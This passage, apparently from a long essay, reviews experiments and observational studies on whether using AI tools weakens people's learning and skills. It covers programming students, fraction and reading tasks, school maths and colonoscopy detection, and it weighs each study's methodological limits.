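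Balepur and colleagues think this result combines two opposite effects. The agent helped people by giving them a better program to start from, but hurt them by leaving them with a weaker understanding of it. When the researchers adjusted for how well each person had done on the first task, the result reversed, and agent users did worse than chatbot users with equally good games.

That reversal is hard to interpret, because whether people finished the first task depended partly on which tool they used. Suppose ten people use each tool, and five in each group are strong programmers. All ten agent users finish the game, but only the five strong programmers finish it with the chatbot. Suppose also that the agent does no harm, so in each group four of the five strong programmers and two of the five weak ones manage the extension. Each group then has six successes. But among people who finished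 the first task, six of the ten agent users succeed (60%), compared with four of the five chatbot users (80%). The agent looks harmful only because this comparison leaves out the weak programmers who couldn't finish the game with the chatbot.

In the real data, background skill predicted success on the first task for chatbot users but not for agent users, which is the pattern that creates this problem. Balepur and colleagues also adjusted for scores on the background quiz, which should help, but 12 multiple-choice questions can't measure everything that makes someone a good programmer. Poor understanding quite plausibly made the extension harder. A cleaner test would let the chatbot users keep working until their games worked, and only then ask both groups to extend their games.

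### Why people preferred the agent anyway

The agent users recognised that they understood their code less well, but most still preferred the agent. The chatbot users, who had not used the agent in the study, also preferred an agent for new tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. They rated being able to switch between the two slightly higher, at 4.1.

The students' reasons were mostly speed and ease. One wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Several felt no need to review the agent's changes because they could see the game working. Another accepted that the chatbot was good for learning but asked "What's the point of learning all this" if an AI could build it.

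The students who said they understood their code well tended to score higher on the questions. In the Trio trial, too, the AI group reported learning less than the others, and one participant admitted to becoming "lazy". These people seem to have had a fair idea of how much learning they were giving up, although other research finds that learners are bad at judging their own progress. The choice may have been reasonable for the students, since they earned course credit for taking part and would never need zic-zac-zoe again, but it would be riskier for someone who had to keep the program running for years.

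The study also has some evidence on ways of using agents, with the same limits as the six patterns. Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes just by sending the next instruction averaged 62%. But the first group had also done better on the background quiz, and even their comprehension average was below that of the chatbot users.

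The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, the lowest of any prompting style, perhaps because they were already confused when they asked. In the Trio trial, however, people who asked for explanations were among the best scorers. This difference is a good reason not to base advice on either study's patterns.

### What happens over a whole course

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 studies of programming published up to early December 2025. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples.

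| Outcome | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Learning, all exams | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |
| Learning, AI barred from the exam | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| Learning, AI allowed in the exam | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |

The overall learning figure of 0.14 is not very informative because it mixes assisted and unassisted performance. In three of the ten learning studies, the AI group kept its AI during the exam and did much better. Only the other seven, where nobody had AI during the exam, measure retained skill. Their estimated effect was close to zero on average, with no clear loss or gain.

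The productivity figure also combines results from different settings. The effect was large in laboratory tasks (0.73), but it was 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, neither distinguishable from zero. The pooled estimate did not rise as newer studies were added, and Maier and colleagues suggest that better models may not drive productivity. That inference now looks weak, because nearly half of the productivity studies tested GitHub Copilot, several with a model as old as GPT-3. Those studies provide little evidence about agents that carry out whole tasks.

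The Trio trial, which appeared too late to be included in the average effect on learning of −0.06, found an average loss of 0.74. That is far outside the average's confidence interval, but the true effect seems to vary a lot from study to study, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 across all the learning studies. A result like the Trio trial's would therefore be unusually bad but not impossible.

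Two explanations could reconcile them. The first is that most of the studies covered courses that lasted weeks and included lessons, exercises and exam revision. AI could replace less than half of a student's practice in such a course, whereas it can replace nearly all of it in a one-hour experiment. The second is that the studies may have understated a real difference. Maier and colleagues note that studies often did not control who used AI. If a quarter or a third of the comparison students secretly used it, as in the Trio pilots, a real difference would shrink towards zero. Six of the ten learning studies also did not assign students at random.

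Individual trials with programming students have produced similarly neutral results for learning. The Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026) describes a large trial in which students did better on the task with AI but showed no significant difference in conceptual understanding. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, cite a 2023 experiment in which AI greatly improved beginners' Python coding but did not significantly affect what they retained, immediately or a week later. These results are evidence against the claim that AI always stops people learning to program.

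### From a one-hour test to daily work

Older experiments on rereading and self-testing showed that a quiz right after a task is a poor measure of lasting skill. Bergh and Vassar's own experiment is useful here because they tested people twice. They gave 55 computer science students three short C programming exercises, with either ChatGPT or web search.

The ChatGPT users scored 89% on the exercises and the others 69%. But on ten questions about the work, answered without seeing their code, the ChatGPT users scored 41% and the others 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so the gap was about the same.

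Two days is still a short time, and the second test used the same questions as the first, so taking the first may have helped students remember some answers. Some questions asked about details of the students' own solutions, which again favours those who wrote the code themselves. The ChatGPT users credited themselves with 45% of the code they submitted, compared with 81% for the others.

Another difficulty is that the models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are much weaker than the agents programmers use in late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because composing a question takes some thought and an agent needs fewer questions. Better agents also make fewer mistakes for users to learn from. But newer models may be better at explaining, and some have learning modes designed for it. None of these randomised experiments tested a 2026 agent,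 so the size of the effect with current tools is unknown.

A single task also can't show how a gap changes over time. A developer who uses Trio every day may catch up in the second week, but one who uses an agent for a new library every week could have fifty small gaps by the end of the year.

In the toy model of practice and forgetting, the important number was *k*, how much a task done with AI teaches compared with the same task done by hand. The Trio trial's results aren't enough to calculate *k*, because nobody took the quiz before the task. If a Python developer with no knowledge of Trio would score 30% by reasoning and guessing, the AI group gained 20 points and the others gained 35, so *k* is about 0.57 and AI users learned a bit over half as much. If that developer would score 45%, the gains were 5 and 20 points, so *k* is 0.25 and AI users learned a quarter as much.

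People's aims may matter as much as the model. In the Trio trial, Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, told 211 undergraduates that their main task was to learn about a topic such as gene editing, and paid them partly by results. As mentioned earlier, those with access to AI did better on later tests taken without it. The two experiments also differed in subject and test, so the instructions may not explain the different results. But a programmer with a deadline is more like the Trio participants, and may learn less from the same AI than a student who is trying to learn.

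There is less evidence about experienced programmers using agents on realistic code. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) watched ten experienced developers use GitHub Copilot's agent to add features to an application they had never seen, in sessions of up to two and a quarter hours. For eight of the ten, success and understanding went together, and those whose code passed most of the tests could also explain it. Of the other two, one couldn't explain code that passed most of the tests, and the other understood the code well although it failed most of them.

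The study shows that a person can use an agent successfully and still understand the result, but with ten people and no comparison group, it can't show how the agent affected anyone's understanding. The groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work also spent the least time testing that work themselves.

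## Does help with reasoning leave people weaker without it?

People use arithmetic, reading and analysis to learn other things and to judge whether an answer makes sense, so these skills are harder to do without than knowledge of a library, which a programmer can look up later. Experiments on these skills conflict at least as much as the coding trials. In some, people who had used AI did worse after losing it than people who had never had it. In others, they did as well or better.

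### Fractions with and without an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the three ten-minute withdrawal experiments mentioned earlier. In the first, 354 American adults worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to three-step calculations. The researchers randomly assigned 191 of them an assistant running on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems alone.

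The former AI users solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for the control group (*d* = 0.45). They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%). Participants were paid the same regardless of performance, and wrong answers had no penalty, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up rather than of inability.

Much of that 17-point gap may come from how the researchers excluded people. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. After this rule and an attention check, the AI group lost 6 of its 191 members and the control group lost 43 of its 163, so the weakest people mostly stayed in the AI group but were removed from the control group. Suppose the excluded people would have solved 20% of the last three problems,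 a reasonable guess for people who solved at most two of the first 12. Including them would lower the control group's average to about 60% and the AI group's to about 56%, which would shrink the gap to 4 points.

Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and ran the experiment again with 667 people. This time everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who got all three wrong, which removed 41 from each group. The former AI users solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77% (*d* = 0.20, confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). With three problems per person, that amounts to one extra failure for every five or six people. The former AI users skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). The second experiment supports a small loss in unassisted performance, but it doesn't establish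 that people in general gave up more.

The gap between the groups may also mean only that the AI users missed some practice, not that they became worse than they had been on arrival. The control group had just done eleven fraction problems by hand, while many AI users had done few or none. Most adults rarely multiply fractions, so those problems were a useful refresher, and one of them was identical to one of the three test problems. A third group that spent the ten minutes on something unrelated would help to settle this. If the AI users did worse than that group, rather than equally well, using the AI had harmed them in some way beyond the missed practice, perhaps by making them less willing to try.

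### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group (no assistant) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

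The people who asked for answers did worst and gave up most often, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. Asking for answers may have caused the worse results. All four groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they began with similar skill and motivation.

The 37 people who ignored the assistant are a reason to doubt this. Like the control group, they worked unaided throughout, but they solved 89% of the final problems while the control group solved 77%. Using AI can't explain that difference, so they were presumably better at fractions or more motivated in a way that three easy problems couldn't detect. If the best people tended to ignore the assistant, those who relied on it most were probably weaker from the start, and some of their 12-point shortfall would have appeared without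 any AI. Liu and colleagues say that this part of the analysis is not necessarily causal.

### Reading

The third experiment tested reading with 201 people. Each question gave two short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether video-game tournaments are a sport, and asked how the writer of one would respond to the other. Participants answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone. On those three, the people who had used GPT-5 got 76% right and the control group got 89% (*d* = 0.42). The GPT-5 group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% in the control group. The researchers counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

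Missed practice is a less convincing explanation for this result, because five questions do little to improve an adult's reading. It seems more likely that some people had stopped making an effort. But only the control group saw a panel of reading tips during the first five questions, including a warning that wrong options are often partly right. Those tips could explain some of the gap.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might stop trying. Getting answers in seconds may change how long people expect a problem to take, so ordinary effort feels excessive. People who never struggle with a problem alone also don't find out that they could have solved it. Both reasons are plausible, but the experiments tested neither. Participants answered the final questions immediately after losing access to the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts even an hour. Participants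 also had nothing to gain from a right answer, and people with more at stake might not have given up.

### A thousand students in a Turkish school

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested AI in lessons where the marks counted. In autumn 2023 they ran four 90-minute sessions in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or computers. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

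Each class practised in one of three ways. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT. A third group had a tutor built on the same model, which was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes.

| | Practice score | Change | Exam score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
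| Books and notes only | 28% | | 32% | |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | +48% | 27% | −17% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | +127% | 32% | none detectable |

The percentage changes sound larger than they are because the starting scores were low. The 17% loss on the exam is a drop of 5.4 marks out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations. This is almost the same size as the loss in the second fractions experiment, though the students, the model and the setting were different. The guided tutor's effect on exam scores was close enough to zero to rule out a loss as large as the plain chatbot's. However, students with the guided tutor more than doubled their practice scores and still learned no more than students with a textbook.

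Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch" and so didn't engage with the problems. Students may also have learned its mistakes, since it was often wrong. The researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. Most of its errors were logical, but students did not do significantly worse on exam problems where it had made more logical errors in the matching practice problem. There were slight signs of harm from its rarer arithmetic errors. If Bastani and colleagues are right about the main cause, more accurate models won't remove the harm. A current chatbot would get nearly all of these problems right, which gives students even less reason to work through them.

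The students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the guided tutor thought they had done significantly better.

When a journal published the study in 2025, it had a new title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which is a fairer summary. The guided tutor differed from the plain chatbot in two ways, since it had the right answers and withheld them from students. The trial can't show for certain which difference protected the students, although the analysis of errors suggests it was the withholding.

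Two observational studies of schoolwork also point to harm. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' work on mathematics problems before and after generative AI became common. Students now take less time to finish problems that AI can easily solve, but only when unsupervised. They also remember less of that material in later supervised tests. The trade publication PPC Land describes research on Chinese pupils in which those who took up AI scored about 23% lower on county-wide exams, a fall of 1.3 standard deviations.

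The Chinese figure is nearly seven times the effect in the Turkish trial. Months of using AI for homework could do more damage than using it in four lessons. But pupils chose whether to use AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. The estimated gap on the national entrance exams was much smaller, at about 5% to 6%.

### Students who learned more with ChatGPT

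Contractor and Reyes found the opposite with an ordinary chatbot without guardrails. Students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about gene editing, carbon capture or blockchain and write a 500-word essay on the topic. The researchers let about half of them use AI and gave that group ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later they took a longer test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

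On the first test, the students with access to AI scored about 63%, compared with 56% for the others. Contractor and Reyes put this gain at 0.27 standard deviations in July 2026 and 0.28 in their October revision. A week after that test, the gain was 0.21 standard deviations, or about 4 points. Graders who didn't know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's second essays somewhat higher.

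These results are uncertain. Students with access to AI were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test, and leaving out everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, which makes it more trustworthy, but a gain of that size could arise by chance about one time in fifteen if access had no effect (p = 0.068). A third of the students with access to AI didn't use it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than these averages.

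The result also fits other trials. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 randomised studies in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot. But this average would be unlikely if learning with AI usually left students weaker.

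The Middlebury students had the same time whether or not they used AI, and most used all of it. Those with AI spent slightly less of it writing and slightly more reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes stress that many students normally use AI to finish sooner. Without AI, students went from about 31% before studying to 50% a week later, a gain of 19 points. AI added about 4 points to that gain, so students with AI learned about 20% more from the same session. If learning is proportional to time spent, a student who used AI to finish in roughly 29 minutes instead of 35 would lose the whole advantage. A student who used it to finish in ten minutes would learn far less than one who worked for 35 minutes without AI.

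Students who hadn't used AI in the experiment guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had access to it guessed 3 points, which was close to the actual effect.

A week is also a short time, and Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after they had tried problems with AI help before a lesson. After the lesson, the researchers randomly assigned the students to spaced self-testing (adaptive or fixed) or to AI-supported study that they directed themselves. The early help could improve initial understanding, but lasting learning depended on the structure of this later practice.

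### A physics tutor

The best-known positive result is from the physics trial mentioned earlier, which Kestin, Miller and colleagues describe in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). Each of the Harvard students took one lesson with an AI tutor and another in class, on surface tension and fluid flow, so that a difference in ability between groups would not skew the comparison. An earlier version of the paper, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reported that students learned "more than twice as much" with the tutor, in less time.

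The tutor also outperformed good teaching. Miller told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught" and called the result "shocking". Kestin and colleagues suggest using such a tutor to introduce difficult material and keeping class time for harder work such as advanced problems and group projects.

However, the trial tested something different from the fractions experiments. It compared two ways of teaching a lesson. The researchers had built the tutor to teach, and its users were there to learn physics rather than just get problems done. The trial shows that AI can teach well, but it provides little evidence about what happens when someone asks a general chatbot to do their work.

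Evidence from mathematics is similar. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study with 274 people, those who saw help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those with no help improved by about 2%. Help written by human tutors did no better. ChatGPT's help included some worked solutions, so seeing an answer doesn't always prevent learning. The effect may depend on whether the learner reads the steps.

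### A business problem and some logic puzzles

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) found no harm from AI help among adults doing a task similar to office work. The researchers gave 1,174 people in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss and several sources of information. Participants had to identify what was going wrong in a business and reply with a proposed solution. Some had an assistant running on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions without AI about the root cause of the problem and the details of the case.

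AI improved the replies by 1.24 standard deviations for people with less education and 0.83 for those with more. Once AI was taken away, the people who had used it did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated group kept a small part of their gain, about 0.17 standard deviations. AI had closed three-quarters of the performance gap between the two groups, but a sizeable gap reopened without it.

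This is good evidence that people took in some of what the AI gave them, but weaker evidence about their skill. The follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so someone could answer them by remembering what the assistant had said and still be no better at diagnosing the next problem. In the fractions experiments, by contrast, people had to do new calculations. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up was not a general test of skill formation.

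They also found that people who used the AI heavily wrote good replies whether or not they made much effort, but did substantially better on the follow-up only if they had stayed engaged with the task. People chose how hard to work, so this comparison has the same weakness as the split between answers and hints.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tried to avoid that weakness by charging for help. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. During the middle part of the experiment, some could pay to reveal the position of a random object. The price was 0.1 points for some of them and 0.18 for others, and a solved puzzle was worth one point. Because the researchers assigned the prices at random, they could compare people who had more reason to ask for help with people who had less.

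All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last parts, both done without help, people with no access to AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order would be expected if AI hindered learning, but the statistical evidence is weak. Wu and colleagues tested only for a loss and set the significance threshold at 10%. In a conventional two-sided test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be about 20%.

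By the end, people in all three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who'd had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, and those who'd had none took about 92. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. Once they accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. This fits the idea that effort matters more than how often people use AI, but again people chose how long to think, so the extra thinking may not have caused the improvement. Overall, the experiment is weak evidence of harm.

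### Brain activity and surveys

Several weaker studies have received much attention. In one, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with neither. Margondai and colleagues report that the more outside help people had, the less connected their brain activity was. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

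Lower brain activity during a task isn't evidence of damage. People presumably think less about long division while using a calculator, but that doesn't mean they have lost the ability to divide. To show that an ability has been lost, researchers would have to test what people can do afterwards. People also struggle to quote an essay someone else wrote, so the 83% mostly shows that the chatbot did the writing. A 2026 critique by Kohrs and colleagues also documents problems with the study's analysis and reporting. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as suggestive at most.

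Two surveys raise a different worry, that people who rely on AI think less critically. Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they said they did. Gerlich found that people who used AI tools more scored lower on critical thinking, especially the youngest. Neither survey can show that AI caused the difference. People who don't enjoy thinking hard may be drawn to AI, and someone who trusts an AI with an easy task may be right not to check it closely. Lee and colleagues also relied on people's own accounts of how critically they had thought.

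### What seems to separate harm from benefit

The better experiments differ in several ways that might explain their results. The effects below are on unassisted performance, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect | Did pay or marks depend on results? | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions (second experiment) | −0.20 | No | Own pace |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | −0.42 | No | Own pace |
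| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | −0.19 | Yes, for practice and exam | Class period |
| Bastani and colleagues, guided tutor | −0.01 | Yes, for practice and exam | Class period |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | +0.21 | Partly | 35 minutes, mostly used in full |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated group | +0.17 | Yes | Own pace, up to an hour |

The best-supported explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking with AI's help, but not when AI does it for them. Most of the evidence compares people who chose how to use AI, and the experiment with fractions shows how misleading such comparisons can be. The Middlebury students who had ChatGPT write for them lost their advantage within a week, but they also chose how to use it, and there were only about six of them.

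Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly steered people towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish trial. The methods included hints instead of answers, a fixed sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. In four of the six, steering students towards doing more of the work themselves raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no detectable difference, even though students in one of them pasted in fewer questions. So how people use AI does seem to matter, although changing their habits doesn't always help.

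Time is probably also a factor, though this is more of a conjecture. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary students in which the harm was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest, while AI users who took as long as everyone else scored the same. That would fit the Middlebury result, where nobody gained much by finishing early. However, the Turkish students also practised in a fixed class period and the plain chatbot still harmed them, so time on a problem only helps if people spend it thinking about the problem.

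Rewards might also matter. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments had nothing to gain from learning fractions, whereas Cruces and colleagues paid people for good answers. But the Turkish students' marks depended on the exam, and they still did worse. Their practice work also counted towards their marks, which may have tempted them to get the right answers however they could. None of these experiments varied only the rewards, so this is a guess.

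The effect could also depend on the kind of knowledge. The clearest losses were in mathematics, where people get better by doing problems. The Middlebury students were learning facts and concepts about an unfamiliar topic, which they could pick up by reading a good explanation. Perhaps a chatbot is a good substitute for a textbook but a bad one for exercises. This is also conjecture, and evidence from the coding trials counts against it, since developers who used AI to learn the Trio library did worse on a quiz that covered concepts and required no coding. Researchers could test it by giving the same students the same chatbot for both exercises and an unfamiliar topic, with equal time and rewards, and seeing whether only learning from the exercises suffered.

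## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

The experiments so far mostly tested students and paid volunteers for an hour or two. To find out whether experienced professionals lose a skill, researchers need measurements of their unassisted performance from before AI arrived. These exist for colonoscopy, because clinics routinely record what each doctor finds.

### Measuring detection in colonoscopy

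In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents the disease. Doctors miss about 26% of adenomas in a single examination, according to Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. The shape of the bowel hides some, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them. AI helps with the second problem by drawing a box around anything suspicious in the live picture.

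The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Guidelines recommend at least 25%, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate is a crude measure, since finding one adenoma counts the same as finding five.

### The fall in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced it. They introduced AI at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and from then on it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

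Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the fall was real and the two groups of patients were similar, the doctors missed every adenoma in about six more patients per hundred.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, so AI seems to have added about 3 points compared with days without it in the same months. The doctors' rate had been higher still before they had any AI, though chance could explain that difference. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggested in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* that a decline in doctors' unaided performance may affect earlier trials of the technology. If doctors in those trials did worse than usual when working without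 AI, the trials exaggerate its benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites one such trial, in which AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%.

### Other explanations for the fall

Clinics were not randomly assigned to use AI, and there was no comparison group that continued without it, so other changes that winter could have caused the decline.

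Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarming symptoms such as bleeding. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), almost the same as without the adjustment, so these differences explain very little of the fall.

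However, the adjustment could account only for what the clinics recorded. It divided patients into two age groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown in 37% of cases. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded. Busier doctors may also have rushed, which the researchers couldn't check because they had no data on how long each examination took. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

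Other measures did not clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed the same, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. If doctors were missing more, they were probably missing small, low-risk growths, but there were too few advanced adenomas and cancers to rule out that they were missing more of those too.

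The fall also varied widely between clinics and between men and women. Detection fell from 34.6% to 24.6% in the two clinics with the highest initial rates, but only from 22.3% to 19.7% in the other two. The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The best performers may have declined more because they had more skill to lose, but unusually high rates also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, even when nothing has changed, because they are partly due to luck.

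Lack of practice is an unlikely cause. The clinics were so much busier in the later period that the doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI, compared with 795 before. The 648 doesn't include some early ones, which the researchers excluded to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma after doing about a fifth fewer unaided examinations for three months.

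Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI, as if waiting for its box to appear. This would be a change of habit rather than a loss of ability, and extra practice might do little to fix it, but it would still matter to patients.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful reading, which they call "skill reallocation", in a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and focus more on the rest. An endoscopist might watch less closely for small growths but take more care to get every part of the bowel into view. They present the Polish study as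 proof that this is already happening. That goes too far, because the study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention, and no result improved clearly enough to suggest that they had put it to better use. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

### Norway, after the AI was removed

Mori also worked on a larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after a period with AI. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Seven were fairly inexperienced, having previously done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind)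 that was 5 mm or larger.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start.

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept over half of their gain mostly because the share of colonoscopies each doctor did changed. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors who had found more polyps from the start did most of the rest. If each doctor had repeated their own first-phase rate, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. Pedersen and colleagues' model, which accounts for who did each colonoscopy, gives an odds ratio of 1.03, or almost no change.

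For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, but the two studies' confidence intervals overlap. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would fit both studies. That would mean a fall from about 28% to 24%, which is smaller than the fall the Polish study reported but still concerning.

Both results could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. On average, the experienced Norwegians' colonoscopies in the last phase took place about four months after those in the AI phase, so any bad habits had time to fade. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary for this reason. They could test this by checking whether detection was lower in the first few weeks after the AI was removed. The Norwegian study also left out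 polyps under 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline limited to the smallest growths, and there is slight evidence of such a decline in the Polish figures.

The Norwegian study is also a weak test of whether experienced doctors lose skills, because they may not have relied on the AI enough to become dependent on it. The AI didn't improve their detection even while it was on, perhaps because some of them disliked it and paid it little attention.

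The effect on the inexperienced doctors is harder to judge. On average, their last-phase colonoscopies came about 17 months after their first-phase ones, and junior doctors might be expected to improve in that time. There was no comparison group that trained for as long without AI, so a flat result could mean that they learned more slowly with it. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, which makes slower learning a less likely explanation.

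### Japan and the Polish trainees

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years after their hospital introduced AI. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. This is evidence against a large, lasting loss of skill, but doctors would normally improve over three years anyway, which could mask some harm from the AI.

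A letter about the Japanese study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a more worrying result. Doctors found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often without AI than with it, and found invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the boxes the AI draws on the screen may distract doctors with trivial growths. But the study was observational, so patients at higher risk of cancer might have been more likely to have a colonoscopy without AI, even though the two groups looked similar. The result also concerns how well doctors work with AI rather than the skill they keep without it.

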